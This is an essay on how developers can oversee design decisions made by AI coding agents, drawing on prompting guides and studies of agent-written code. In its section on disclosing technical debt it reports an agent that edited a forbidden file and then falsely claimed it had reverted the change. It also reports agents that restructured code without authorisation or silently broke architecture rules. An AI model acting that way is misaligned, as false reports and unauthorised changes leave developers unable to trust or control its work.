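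Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a sample prompt against adding features, refactoring or creating abstractions beyond the task, and it includes the line "Don't design for hypothetical future requirements". Anthropic recommends this prompt for preventing unrequested tidying at high effort settings, where the model may deliberate more than a routine task needs.

The two Anthropic prompts are compatible, though they may seem to conflict, because one concerns inputs that are valid today and the other concerns hypothetical requirements. An address change after the parcel has left is a valid input today, so a general solution must handle it. Splitting an order between two addresses is hypothetical until the shop decides to offer it. The distinction is hard for the agent to apply when the shop has already decided but nobody has told the agent.

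OpenAI's current advice is similar. The sample coding prompt in its guide *Using GPT-6.2* includes instructions to reuse existing logic, keep code readable and avoid "unnecessary indirection and abstraction". The guide leaves developers to describe the project's conventions, the behaviour that existing code relies on and how narrowly to limit a change.

Developers can add or omit these prompts, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave by default. Companies also change their built-in instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. An evaluation that only runs tests could miss a change in design quality.

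### Saying nothing, or naming the debt

When the quick change and the sound design differ, an agent can make the quick change silently, make it and tell the user about the technical debt it creates, ask first, or restructure the code without being asked.

The agent can leave out a design's shortcomings when the developer would have no use for the information. If she wants a script to count last month's returns and will delete it afterwards, she doesn't need a list of the ways it would fail with ten times as many orders. A developer who gets five hypothetical shortcomings with every change will stop reading them, including any that matter. But leaving things out means the agent decides what is too trivial to mention, and the developer can't take its judgement about design for granted.

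For most other small changes that work today, the agent should make the change and tell the developer what it left out, when that will matter, and roughly what the sounder design would involve. For example, it might report that the shop can store only one address per order, that this will be a problem if customers can ever split an order across addresses, and that the fix would be a separate table of deliveries. The developer can read this in a few seconds and still ask for the sounder design.

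The agent should put the note in its final message. In a guide for developers, OpenAI says the model should make that message understandable on its own, because the application hides earlier progress updates once the final message appears. The guide also calls for the model to flag its assumptions and decisions.

Other sample prompts could discourage the agent from disclosing shortcuts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains one that forbids "unsolicited warnings" about hypothetical risks, and another, meant to improve writing style, that tells the model not to say what will remain unchanged. A developer who copies these to get shorter messages may also lose the sentence about the separate table. She could prevent this by instructing the agent to always mention known shortcuts in the final message.

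An agent can disclose only the debt it has noticed. The agent that edited four files of matplotlib's display code had misjudged where the problem was, so it knew of no shortcut to report. A reviewer can therefore infer very little from the absence of a note.

The notes may also be false. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 incidents in which an agent made an unsupported claim about something it had done or investigated. In one, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had reverted the change. A note in which the agent admits a gap is probably more reliable than one in which it reports success, but none of this research compares the two.

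### Asking first

Even an accurate note may have no effect. A developer who had Claude play several roles in a software project described a case in which two project documents conflicted. The intended design kept text extracted from web pages in MinIO, a file store that other parts of the system already used. Claude, acting as product owner, noticed that the requirements suggested something else. It approved storing the text in the main database because that was simpler for a first version, and noted that the text could move to MinIO later. More code later depended on that choice, which cluttered the database and tied the system's services more closely together.

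In a second run, Claude began with the same choice but switched to MinIO after the developer asked it to reason through the trade-offs and present its preferred option with pros and cons. With one run of each kind, the difference in later code quality could be partly luck. But Claude had already found the conflict in the first run, and if it had asked, the developer could have settled it in one sentence, before anything relied on the answer.

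The agent should ask a question if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time it would take to fix, is more than the time the developer would spend answering. Suppose answering takes ten minutes, including the interruption. If a wrong guess about the warehouse would take four hours to fix, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 4%. If the guess is about the wording of a button, which takes two minutes to change, the agent should never ask.

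The objection is that agents may ask too many questions. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A developer with this habit would appear to decide but would be deferring to the agent. A question also stops the work if she is away from her desk. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

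How often an agent asks for clarification depends partly on its prompt. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes an earlier prompt that OpenAI optimised for "bias for action", among other things, and says that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

One remedy in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide is for the model to finish all the work it already has permission to do before asking the user to approve a concrete result. That suits a decision such as whether to publish a finished website, but it suits design less well, because a working program built around one answer makes the other answers look like more work. For design questions, it is better if the agent asks early and meanwhile builds the parts that don't depend on the answer. OpenAI describes how applications can let GPT-6.2 do this. In the shop, the agent could ask who owns the address and, while waiting, write the check for whether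 the parcel has left.

Early questions can't catch every unknown. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* points out that some turn up only deep in the implementation, and that one of them may reveal that the problem needs an entirely different solution. An agent that finds the warehouse's copy of the address halfway through should ask the developer about it then, even if the developer has already approved a plan.

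### Restructuring unasked

Restructuring without permission is seldom right. The developer asked for an address form and now has to review a reorganised order service as well. If something breaks, she can't easily tell which change caused it. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent moving a service restructured the code without authorisation and broke dependencies across the workspace.

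The best argument for restructuring code without being asked is that the developer may never ask. Each small addition can be reasonable by itself, but they accumulate. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.7's main function had 240 lines after eight additions. A developer who never looks at the code won't know that it needs restructuring. But the agent can propose the work without doing it. It can finish the requested form, report that the function that saves orders is becoming hard to change, and offer to split it up in a separate change, which the developer can review, postpone or refuse.

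Sometimes the request can't work without restructuring. Suppose a developer asks for a form to change a delivery address, but both the order service and the accounts program write to that address. If the form saves through one program, the other may overwrite the change an hour later. Giving the address a single owner is then part of the job. The agent should still tell the developer about this change before it starts, since she may not know that a second program is involved.

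## Choosing which design decisions to hand over

The agent will make any design decision the developer doesn't mention. She may be happy with that in most cases, but she can make a decision herself or check the agent's choice only if she knows the task involves that decision. The first step is therefore to list the decisions the agent will make if she says nothing.

### Listing the decisions in a request

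Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives the example of a one-sentence request for a login system that checks a user's password and returns a session token, a piece of data showing that the user has logged in. In fewer than a dozen lines, the generated code settled five matters that the request left open:

- It stored passwords using MD5, a method too weak for the purpose.
- Its session tokens had no signature and never expired.
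- After three failed attempts, it raised a bare error that told the rest of the program very little.
- It kept sessions in memory, so everyone would have to log in again after a restart.
- It searched its records one by one, which gets slower as their number grows.

A test that logs in with the right password would pass anyway.

Wu counts a choice as an unstated assumption if the request doesn't contain it, the code acts on it, and an alternative would also fit the request but behave differently. By this definition, 180 small programming tasks contained 676 assumptions, with at least two in each task. Most concerned invalid input, errors, speed or the form of the results. Only 4% of the tasks involved a choice about storage and 3% a choice about security, but bad choices in these areas can do the most damage. A shop's software would involve many more storage and security choices.

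The developer can ask a model for the list. Wu prompts the model to name every design decision in the code that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The alternatives help the developer see that there was a choice, since "sessions are in memory" reads like a fact until "or in a database" follows it. The lists aren't complete, however. The best set-up with open models scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed decisions and false ones. The leading models may do better.

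Asking about design decisions takes less work before the agent writes the code. Many agents can produce a plan, but a developer can easily overlook a decision in a long document. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer building software for academic conferences. The agent's plan says it will hide reviewers' names from authors. He accepts it without noticing that reviewers will still see authors' names, or that there was a choice to make. The paper's tool, Aporia, asks the developer yes-or-no questions, five at a time, and keeps a list of the answers. In a study of 14 programmers, participants understood the finished code more accurately with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. The study is small, but it suggests that developers would do better to ask the agent for questions than for a plan.

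### How agents settle what nobody specified

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, describe five mechanisms by which agents make architectural decisions that almost nobody reviews as such:

- **Choice of model.** Models structure code differently, so switching models can change the design.
- **Division of work.** Some agents give different files to different sub-agents, and that split shapes the boundaries between the program's parts.
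- **Defaults.** Without rules from the developer, an agent falls back on what its training data made likely.
- **Templates and whole-project generation.** One request can settle the framework (the ready-made code that a program builds on), the database, the login system and the hosting together.
- **Connections to other services.** The tool determines whether the system uses a shared standard for these or its own code.

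Other research shows how strong the defaults are. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a total of 810 open-ended requests, such as "add caching", across four projects, without naming any product. The model chose Stripe in all 21 answers about payments and PostgreSQL in 24 of 45 answers about databases. It wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

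In one project, Fable 5 built a login system that ran in the user's browser, explaining that Supabase, a hosted service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It had therefore based the design on what it could set up itself, although it said so and made Supabase easy to add later. Fable 5 named a product that could replace its home-made solution in about a third of cases. Ong and Vikati's firm sells this kind of research to companies that want agents to choose their tools, but the counts are still useful.

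The choice of agent also affects the design. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. The two agents' most frequent choices matched in only 7 of 12 categories.

Konrad and colleagues illustrate the effect of the request itself with a customer-service chatbot. They had Claude Code build it from three different prompts:

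| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | Question loader, chat handler |
| Answers in a fixed data format, with a check of that format | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retries, fallback answer |
| A chatbot that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass customers to a person | 827 | 6 | List of tools, loop that runs them, SQLite database |

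Konrad and colleagues go too far in concluding that wording alone produced different systems for the same task. The prompts asked for different features, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a list. They call the exercise an "illustration, not experimental proof" and acknowledge that the prompts already contained architectural expectations. They also ran each prompt only once. The design choices that the prompts, as they summarise them, didn't request are more informative. For example, all three systems used the same web framework, and the third included a database.

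A later experiment held the features constant. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 add 60 business rules, one after another, to two versions of a program for a veterinary clinic. In the Spring framework version, each new rule was another statement in an existing method. In the OfficeFloor version, it was a new function and a new link in a configuration file. The experiment had four conditions, ranging from the bare request to one that included a formula for scoring the code's structure, with ten runs of each.

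The instructions hardly affected the total complexity of either version, but they changed how it was distributed 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. So the framework largely determined how much the wording of later requests mattered. This is a reason to look closely at a project's first structural choices, since every later request inherits them. However, the experiment covered only one small part of one program, and Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor. The code that was more spread out also did worse on comprehension, cost and time than the more concentrated code.

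### Four tests for each decision

Once the developer has a list, she can ask four questions about each item.

**How common is the problem?** Agents do best on problems that many people have already solved, as their nearly perfect record of producing working Kalah programs suggests. But a common problem can also have a common bad solution, such as storing passwords with MD5, which plenty of old example code does.

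**How much depends on facts the agent can't see?** Twenty-two people at a July 2026 conference on software patterns discussed which architectural work should stay with humans. They noted that AI doesn't know a team's skills or its organisation's strategy and constraints (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026, *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*). The shop's agent can't tell from the code that the contract with the carrier ends in March or that only one employee understands the database. The developer can state such facts in the request, but only those she remembers. Agents don't always stop when a fact is missing. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) reports that agents in several industrial projects simplified things, relied on wrong assumptions or went ahead without relevant context. An agent's tests may rest on the same assumption as its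 code and so fail to expose it.

**How soon would a mistake show?** If the packing list prints badly, the warehouse staff will complain the same morning. Weak password storage may go unnoticed until somebody steals the database. The longer a mistake stays hidden, the more code developers add that relies on it, and the harder it becomes to correct.

**How hard would the decision be to reverse?** This is close to Martin Fowler's test of what counts as architecture. The work of reversing a decision includes converting stored data, changing other programs and dealing with the people affected. One participant in van Heesch and colleagues' study would accept a design without fully understanding it if its "blast radius", the extent of the damage it could do, was limited. Another grew more cautious as a project approached having "10 million users in a database".

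The other three questions matter mainly when a decision is hard to reverse. In that case, the developer has good reason to review the design if the problem is unusual or a mistake would stay hidden. If the agent lacks facts, she may have reason to make the decision herself, because she would have to supply those facts anyway.

The conference group similarly agreed that the amount of human oversight should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change. This agreement shows that the rule appeals to people who think about architecture, but nobody has tested whether following it leads to better systems. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and only five rated themselves proficient or expert in architecture.

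How much developers hand over seems to depend more on personal habit than on the type of decision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning and 39% in security, compared with 53% in testing. Those figures fit the four tests, but the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in architecture also more often approved the agents' actions without close review. A developer who trusts agents in general may therefore hand over decisions she would have kept had she considered each one separately.

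### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing everything would use up much of the time that the agent saves. A review is worth its price when

fall in the chance of a serious flaw × cost of that flaw > cost of the review

Here are two cases with invented figures:

| Decision | Fall in the chance of a serious flaw | Cost of the flaw | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of an internal script | 0.2 | 4 hours | 0.8 hours | 2 hours |
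| Ownership of customer data | 0.2 | 400 hours | 80 hours | 8 hours |

The developer should review data ownership and skip reviewing the script. Review is equally effective for both, but a flaw in data ownership would do more harm.

The 0.2 is how much the review lowers the chance of a flaw, for example from 30% to 10%. It is less than the original chance unless the reviewer catches everything. If the reviewer wouldn't recognise the flaw, the reduction is zero and the review is a waste of time however much is at stake. Even a mediocre review can be worthwhile in the data-ownership case, where eight hours of review need only lower the chance of a flaw by just over 2 percentage points. For the script, a two-hour review would have to lower it by more than 50 points.

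A ten-minute review of the script would only need to lower the chance of a flaw by a little more than 4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the agent is going to copy the script's layout into 20 others, the same flaw could waste 80 hours, and a two-hour review of the first script would save 16 hours on average.

These figures have to be guesses, because the published experiments mostly counted code smells and failed tests, not serious design flaws or how many of them a reviewer prevents. A rough guess is enough when one side of the comparison is ten times the other, as it is for data ownership. Hours also don't measure harm that fixing the code can't undo, such as the wrong person seeing a customer's address.

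The rule compares reviewing a design with accepting it unseen, but sometimes the developer should make the decision herself. For example, to review an agent's choice of who should own customers' addresses, she would have to find out which programs use them and what the business plans to do with them, which is most of the work of deciding.

### Whether cheap code changes what counts as architecture

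If an agent can rewrite a program in an afternoon, a bad design is easier to replace, so designs need less review under the rule. Programmers disagree about how far this reasoning holds.

The programmer Chad Fowler argues in *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026) that design decisions have been hard to change for two reasons. Some required rewriting a lot of code. Others affected what much of the system means, such as which part has authority over which data. Agents greatly reduce the first difficulty but do little about the second. To tell the two kinds of decision apart, he suggests imagining that an agent rebuilt the whole system tomorrow and asking whether anyone would care if a particular feature of the design had changed. Nobody would mind a different web framework, but people would mind if the payments program could now write directly to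 the company's ledger, or if customer data could leave a region it was supposed to stay in.

Chad Fowler concludes that architecture matters more when code is easy to produce. If changing who may access what takes six months, nobody does it casually. An agent can make the same change in seconds while fixing something else, and the tests may still pass. Fowler suggests asking whether you would miss a boundary if it were gone, but he points out that this doesn't help a developer who has forgotten why the boundary exists.

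*Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a post on Ayende's blog, also argues that architecture has become more important, but its reasoning starts from how long the software will last. For a one-off program, the author usually doesn't look at the code at all and would generate a new version if the need came up again in six months. The author's main projects last for decades. In those projects, clear boundaries let an agent work with only the relevant part of the system and let a reviewer understand the change. If agents add 30,000 lines of dense code a day, nobody can keep up, and the owners lose control of the project.

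The sources disagree about the code inside those boundaries. Chad Fowler wants automatic checks to enforce more and more of the architecture, so that less of it depends on people reading code, but he doesn't advise teams to stop reading code now. The Ayende post treats human understanding of the code as essential to a long-lived project. Van Heesch and colleagues didn't settle whether code still needs to be easy to maintain if AI can rewrite entire systems.

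Many of the refactorings in CodeTaste caused regressions, which is a reason to be cautious about large rewrites for now. Newer models may do better, but stored data would remain a problem, because new code for the order service would still have to handle every order in the old format. Sagenschneider's results also cast some doubt on Chad Fowler's example of the web framework. Users may not care which framework the shop uses, but the choice can affect how well the code keeps its structure through the next 60 changes.

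### How developers have used models for design

Before agents were common, many developers asked chatbots about design. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. The conversations contained 376 design tasks. Developers began 32% of these tasks by asking for knowledge, such as what a particular design pattern is. They began 30% by asking for code that met design requirements, 24% by asking for a recommended design, and 14% by asking ChatGPT to check a design.

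Just over half of the tasks concerned the detailed design of classes, and 30% concerned the architecture of the system. The number of exchanges varied with the subject:

| Type of task | Median number of exchanges |
|---|---|
| Choosing or applying a design pattern | 2 |
| Designing an interface between parts | 3 |
| Designing a data model | 4 |
| Security | 10.5 |
| Architecture | 11 |
| Untangling dependencies between parts | 12 |

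Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture takes longer because the answer depends on the project, while design patterns have names and well-documented uses. This matches the first two tests. However, the number of exchanges doesn't show whether the final design was good, and a developer may spend longer on a question because it matters more.

In June 2025, the researchers also surveyed 65 practitioners. The most commonly mentioned benefits were finding design information more easily than with a search engine (25 people) and catching design flaws early (22). The most common complaints were long answers (32) and code that didn't run (28). Only 5.8% of those invited replied, the models are now old, and the conversations studied were ones developers chose to make public.

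More importantly, a developer who got a design from ChatGPT usually had to add it to the project herself, which gave her a chance to reject it. Today's coding agents can go from the request to the finished change without giving her that chance.

Developers have mostly wanted to keep the final say. About a fifth of the Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* wanted AI to carefully review a proposed design, but one said it should not "own critical decisions or trade-offs". Some of the experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* were already keeping control of design decisions in 2025. One refused to use agents for system design, while another asked an agent to challenge his own proposal.

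The developer can still use the agent when she makes the decision herself. She can propose that the order service should own addresses and ask the agent for the strongest objections and the alternatives. She may need the alternatives even when the agent's first design works. One participant in van Heesch and colleagues' study worried that accepting a sound solution without exploring the subject would mean missing many other possible solutions.

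### Typical decisions

The table applies the four tests to the shop, but the answers can change with circumstances. Almost any design will do for a demo that the developer will delete next week, as long as the demo contains no real customer data. A script's layout deserves a review if dozens of other scripts will copy it.

| Decision | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of an internal script | Accept | Few people rely on it, and an agent can rewrite it quickly |
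| Names and files inside one part of the system | Accept | No other part depends on them |
| Appearance of the packing list | Accept | Staff will notice a mistake at once, and it is easy to fix |
| Web framework for a new program | Accept after review | Agents know the common ones well, but the choice affects every later change |
| Database tables for a new feature | Accept after review | The problem is common, but stored data makes the tables harder to change each month |
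| Messages between the order service and the warehouse | Accept after review | Two programs depend on them, and the agent may have seen only one |
| Login and password storage | Accept after review | Good standard solutions exist, but a weak one passes ordinary tests |
| Use of an outside service | Accept after review | The agent may not know the shop's budget or contracts, and may avoid a service because it can't open an account |
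| Which part owns customers' addresses | Decide oneself | Many programs will rely on the answer, and it depends on the shop's plans |
| Who may see customer data, and how long to keep it | Decide oneself | It depends on the law and on promises to customers, and a leak is irreversible |
| What to do when an address changes after dispatch | Decide oneself | It is a business rule that depends on the carrier's terms and on who pays |
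| How to divide the system between teams | Decide oneself | It depends on people's skills and workloads, which the code doesn't show |

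## Getting the agent to consider the whole design

A developer who wants to review a design, or to make part of it herself, needs to see it before the agent writes the code. She can get there in five steps:

1. State what the system must do well and which changes are likely later.
2. Ask for two or three designs with their trade-offs, before any code.
3. Choose one.
4. Write down the rules that the chosen design depends on.
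5. Turn as many of those rules as possible into automatic checks.

This takes time, so it suits the address form better than the layout of a script. Researchers have also tested asking for several designs much less than they have tested written structure and automatic checks.

### A weak and a strong request

A weak request for the address form might read:

> Let customers change the delivery address of an order. Use a clean, well-structured design.

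Judging by the Kalah study and SlopCodeBench, the second sentence may make the code tidier but does little else. The request also leaves out the warehouse entirely. A stronger one might read:

> Let customers change the delivery address of an order until the parcel has left. The order service owns this address. Changing it must not alter the address saved in the customer's account. The warehouse program copies the address when packing starts.
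>
> The most important requirement is that no parcel goes to an address that the customer has successfully replaced. The second is that the customer gets an answer within two seconds. Customers can do without address changes while the warehouse program is down.
>
> Next spring we will let customers split an order between two addresses. We have no plans for a second carrier.
>
> Don't write code yet. Read both programs and list anything important that you can't find out. Then propose two or three designs that differ in how the warehouse learns of a change. For each, describe what happens if the label has already been printed, which programs have to change, and how hard it would be to add split orders. Recommend one and wait for my choice.

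The developer has made the decisions that depend on the business, such as who owns the address. She has left open how the two programs communicate, where the agent can probably think of options she would miss. She included the sentence about the carrier to discourage over-engineering.

### Starting from quality goals

Long before coding agents, architects had a method for this called Attribute-Driven Design. It derives a system's structure from its most important requirements, including quality goals such as speed, security and ease of change. The architect ranks the requirements and then works in rounds. In each round, she picks a few requirements and a part of the system to divide. She selects known solutions, such as patterns or frameworks, and uses them to define new parts and the connections between them. She then records her decisions and checks whether the design meets the round's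 goals. Goals should include a measure where possible, because "fast" is too vague to check a design against.

In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 follow this method in the Cursor editor. They described each step to it, because models tended to make up the steps when asked about the method. They also gave it ranked requirements and told it to act as an architect. They had it plan the rounds in advance and keep the whole design in a single document. An earlier attempt with a separate document for each round had produced structures that didn't form a single design.

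One test was a hotel pricing system with a published design. The model made broadly similar decisions, though Cervantes and colleagues point out that some, such as dividing the system into small services, are very common today. The other test was an event ticketing system they had invented for teaching. Two professional architects reviewed the model's design for this system against eight requirements. They agreed that it fully met two, partly met four and failed one, and they disagreed about the eighth.

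The failed requirement was recovery from a major outage. The design made a component inside the payment service responsible for switching to a backup region, but recovery concerns the whole system. The documentation still impressed the architects, as it had taken only a couple of hours to produce.

The researchers had approved nearly everything the model proposed, to see how good its unaided design would be. When they did object, the design usually improved. Late in the process, for example, the model proposed adding a service mesh, an extra layer that manages communication between services. When the researchers questioned the complexity, it agreed that an improved version of an existing component would be enough. A model's agreement doesn't prove that the person was right, so the developer should ask what the simpler version would lose.

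The model also made mistakes that a request alone doesn't prevent. It largely ignored an external venue management system that was in the requirements, and it often didn't stop for review after a step. Cervantes and colleagues conclude that the method works as a close collaboration with an architect who is experienced enough to question the results.

They also tried the hotel system with three simpler prompts that left out the method. The designs were less detailed, and two had a service sending prices to outside systems that were supposed to fetch the prices themselves. This is weak evidence for the method, because they compared only one design per prompt and two of the researchers wrote the textbook on Attribute-Driven Design. Sonnet 3.7 is also far behind current models.

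### Comparing designs before there is any code

For the address form, the agent might come back with these designs:

| Design | If the label is already printed | If a program is down |
|---|---|---|
| The order service saves the change and then sends the warehouse a message | The parcel may leave with the old address before anyone reads the message | Customers can still change addresses while the warehouse program is down |
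| The order service saves the change only after the warehouse confirms it | The warehouse reprints the label or refuses the change | Customers can't change addresses while the warehouse program is down |
| The warehouse keeps no copy and fetches the address when it prints the label | The parcel goes to the old address | The warehouse can't print labels while the order service is down |

The developer's most important goal rules out the first and third designs as they stand. The second has a drawback she has already said she can accept, so she chooses it. If she had ranked the goals differently, the first design might have been better, and an agent would probably build it if nobody mentioned printed labels.

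This step rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Cervantes and colleagues did not ask their model to analyse trade-offs and left that for later research. In CodeTaste, having a model choose among several plans had mixed results, even though that model had seen a description of the right answer, which a developer doesn't have. But a few paragraphs about each design take little effort, and the developer can reject a design without throwing away any code.

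An agent can also satisfy the request with one serious design and two obviously bad ones. To guard against this, the developer can ask the agent what the shop's priorities would have to be for each design to be the best choice. If the agent can't give a plausible answer for a design, it should replace that design.

### Describing the structure

Once she has chosen, the developer shouldn't expect the agent to work out the rest of the structure from the requirements. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, a Siemens paper, reports what happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to do this for a task manager with separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. In the intended design, services communicate through an event bus, a shared channel on which one service announces an event and others react. They never call each other directly.

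Sonnet 4.6 built the program three times from the features and data fields alone. All three versions worked, but none had an event bus. A model judge, also Sonnet 4.6, gave them an average of 5.08 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for versions built from a prose description of the architecture. Part of this gap arose because the judge marked programs down for departing from a design that the agent had not been given. The scores for code quality, which depend less on that design, were also lower (7.33 compared with 9.00).

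The main experiment compared five ways of writing the description. Six models each built the program three times from each version, for a total of 90 runs. One version was ordinary prose. The other four added either diagrams and numbered rules, a formal description of the web interface (OpenAPI), a notation that divides a system into nested parts (C4), or TypeScript interfaces. All five were meant to contain the same information.

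| Model | Prose | Best format | Worst format | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 (diagrams and rules) | 8.33 (C4) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 (TypeScript) | 6.58 (OpenAPI) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 (diagrams and rules) | 6.08 (prose) | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 (C4) | 5.75 (prose) | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 (OpenAPI) | 5.58 (prose) | 1.67 |
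| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 (OpenAPI) | 4.50 (TypeScript) | 2.42 |

The format hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, and mattered much more for some of the weaker ones. The pattern isn't perfect, since GPT-5 had a slightly larger gap between formats than GPT-5-mini. Many of these gaps could also be luck. Three runs of Haiku 4.5 on the same format scored between 5.50 and 8.00. When GPT-5 rescored some of the programs, its scores correlated only moderately with Sonnet's (0.47).

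For the weakest models, there is firmer evidence from an automatic count of how many of the program's 25 web routes (the addresses at which it accepts requests) were implemented. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented only 33% of the routes from prose, but all of them from the TypeScript interfaces. Sonnet 4.6 implemented every route from every format, and the prose version used less than half as many tokens as the diagrams and rules.

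Clear prose is therefore probably enough for the leading models of late 2026, although the evidence comes from a single small system. Developers who use a cheap model should consider writing the interfaces in code.

The experiment also showed that rules can conflict with a feature. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it. The task service has that information, but the comment service isn't allowed to call it. In some runs the agent broke the rule without saying so, while in the best ones it had the part that receives web requests pass the information along. Before giving rules to an agent, the developer can trace one request through the system and check that each part can get the data it needs. She can also tell the agent to stop and report any conflict.

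### What required structure can cost

Rules can make it harder for an agent to write working code. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) had agents build the server side of a web application in 80 tasks across eight web frameworks. Every version had to offer the same interface, so the same tests applied to all. Some tasks let the agent choose the structure, while others required a layered architecture, a particular database, a particular library for accessing it, or a combination of these.

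Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half of the test checks when they were free to choose. With the full set of requirements, their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points, with drops ranging from 17 to 45. Ghimire and Damian cite the average as 27 points, but Dente and colleagues still give 30 in the abstract of their October 2026 conference version.

By comparing tasks that differed in only one requirement, the researchers estimated what each one cost:

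| Requirement | Average change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Layered architecture | −9.1 |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 |
| SQLAlchemy library for using the database | −1.5 |
| Sequelize library for using the database | −0.6 |

The databases account for most of the loss. I would not attribute all of that to architecture, because a program that has to store its data in a real database has more to get right. The layered architecture is closer to what a developer means by a design rule, and it led to a drop of about nine points.

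The agents mostly obeyed the rules. Dente and colleagues gave a program zero if it broke a required structure, but scores would still have dropped by 28 points on average without that penalty. In about 71% of the failed runs they analysed, the server started and had the right routes but behaved wrongly, often because of a faulty database query. So a program that follows every design rule still needs thorough tests of its behaviour.

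A rule can also help by removing a choice. GPT-5.2 passed 78% of checks with no requirements, 49% with the layered architecture and 27% once it also had to use PostgreSQL. When the researchers also specified the database library, its score rose to 48%. They suggest that naming the library made the intended approach clearer.

Scores also varied by framework. They averaged about 50% in Express, Koa and Flask, which leave most things explicit in the code, and about 25% in Django and FastAPI, which rely more on built-in conventions.

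In the remaining 20 tasks, agents had to restore missing features in applications that already had layers and a database. GPT-5.2 completed 50% or 55% of them, depending on the agent program, and the other models completed fewer than half. Newer models may lose less, but the result is a reason to leave out any rule that doesn't protect something the developer cares about.

### Where to keep the rules

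An agent that starts a new session next month won't remember the chosen design, so developers usually put the rules in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for it to read each time. If the shop keeps its programs in one project, part of the file might look like this:

```
orders/      order service; owns the delivery address of each order
warehouse/   packing lists and address labels

Only code in orders/ may import orders/database.
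Save an address change only after the warehouse has confirmed it.
```

The first two lines are a map of the project, and the others are rules. Importing a file makes its code available to another file, so the third line prevents the warehouse program from using the order service's database code.

The evidence that such files help is mixed, according to Ghimire and Damian's review. In one study, agents with an AGENTS.md file finished sooner and wrote fewer tokens. Other controlled studies found little or no gain in the share of tasks solved, and higher costs. Agents generally followed explicit instructions, but an overview of the project didn't help them. In one comparison, the most useful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

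These results suggest keeping the file short and using it mainly for rules that an agent couldn't infer from the code. But they measure success on individual tasks, and a rule about who owns an address might not help until several changes later.

### Whether context files match the code

Context files can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 of them, from 3,346 open-source projects, with the code they describe. They checked 41,090 path claims, which name a file or folder, and 184 dependency rules, which state what one part of a project may import.

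The maps were mostly accurate. A program couldn't find 5.3% of the named paths, but many of those were examples or other text that didn't describe the project. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of the claims were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files, which are written for people. They also followed initially correct claims for a median of 1.7 months. Only 2.6% went out of date, and developers or their agents fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. Claims that nobody fixed immediately tended to stay wrong.

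The rules were less reliable. At least 33 of the 184 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all stayed broken. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that had appeared to hold.

In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. The teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. One file prohibits a user-interface library because the team is removing it. The code imported that library 132 times when the team wrote the rule and 74 times at the end of the study. Another file prohibits a standard data-format library in business code, which still imported it 107 times.

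An agent working on such a project reads a rule in one place and dozens of counterexamples in another. Ghimire and Damian propose experiments to test which it follows. In the meantime, they recommend marking the rule as a goal and listing the exceptions. The shop's file could state that the warehouse program must not use the order service's database code, that two old reports still do, and that nobody should add a third.

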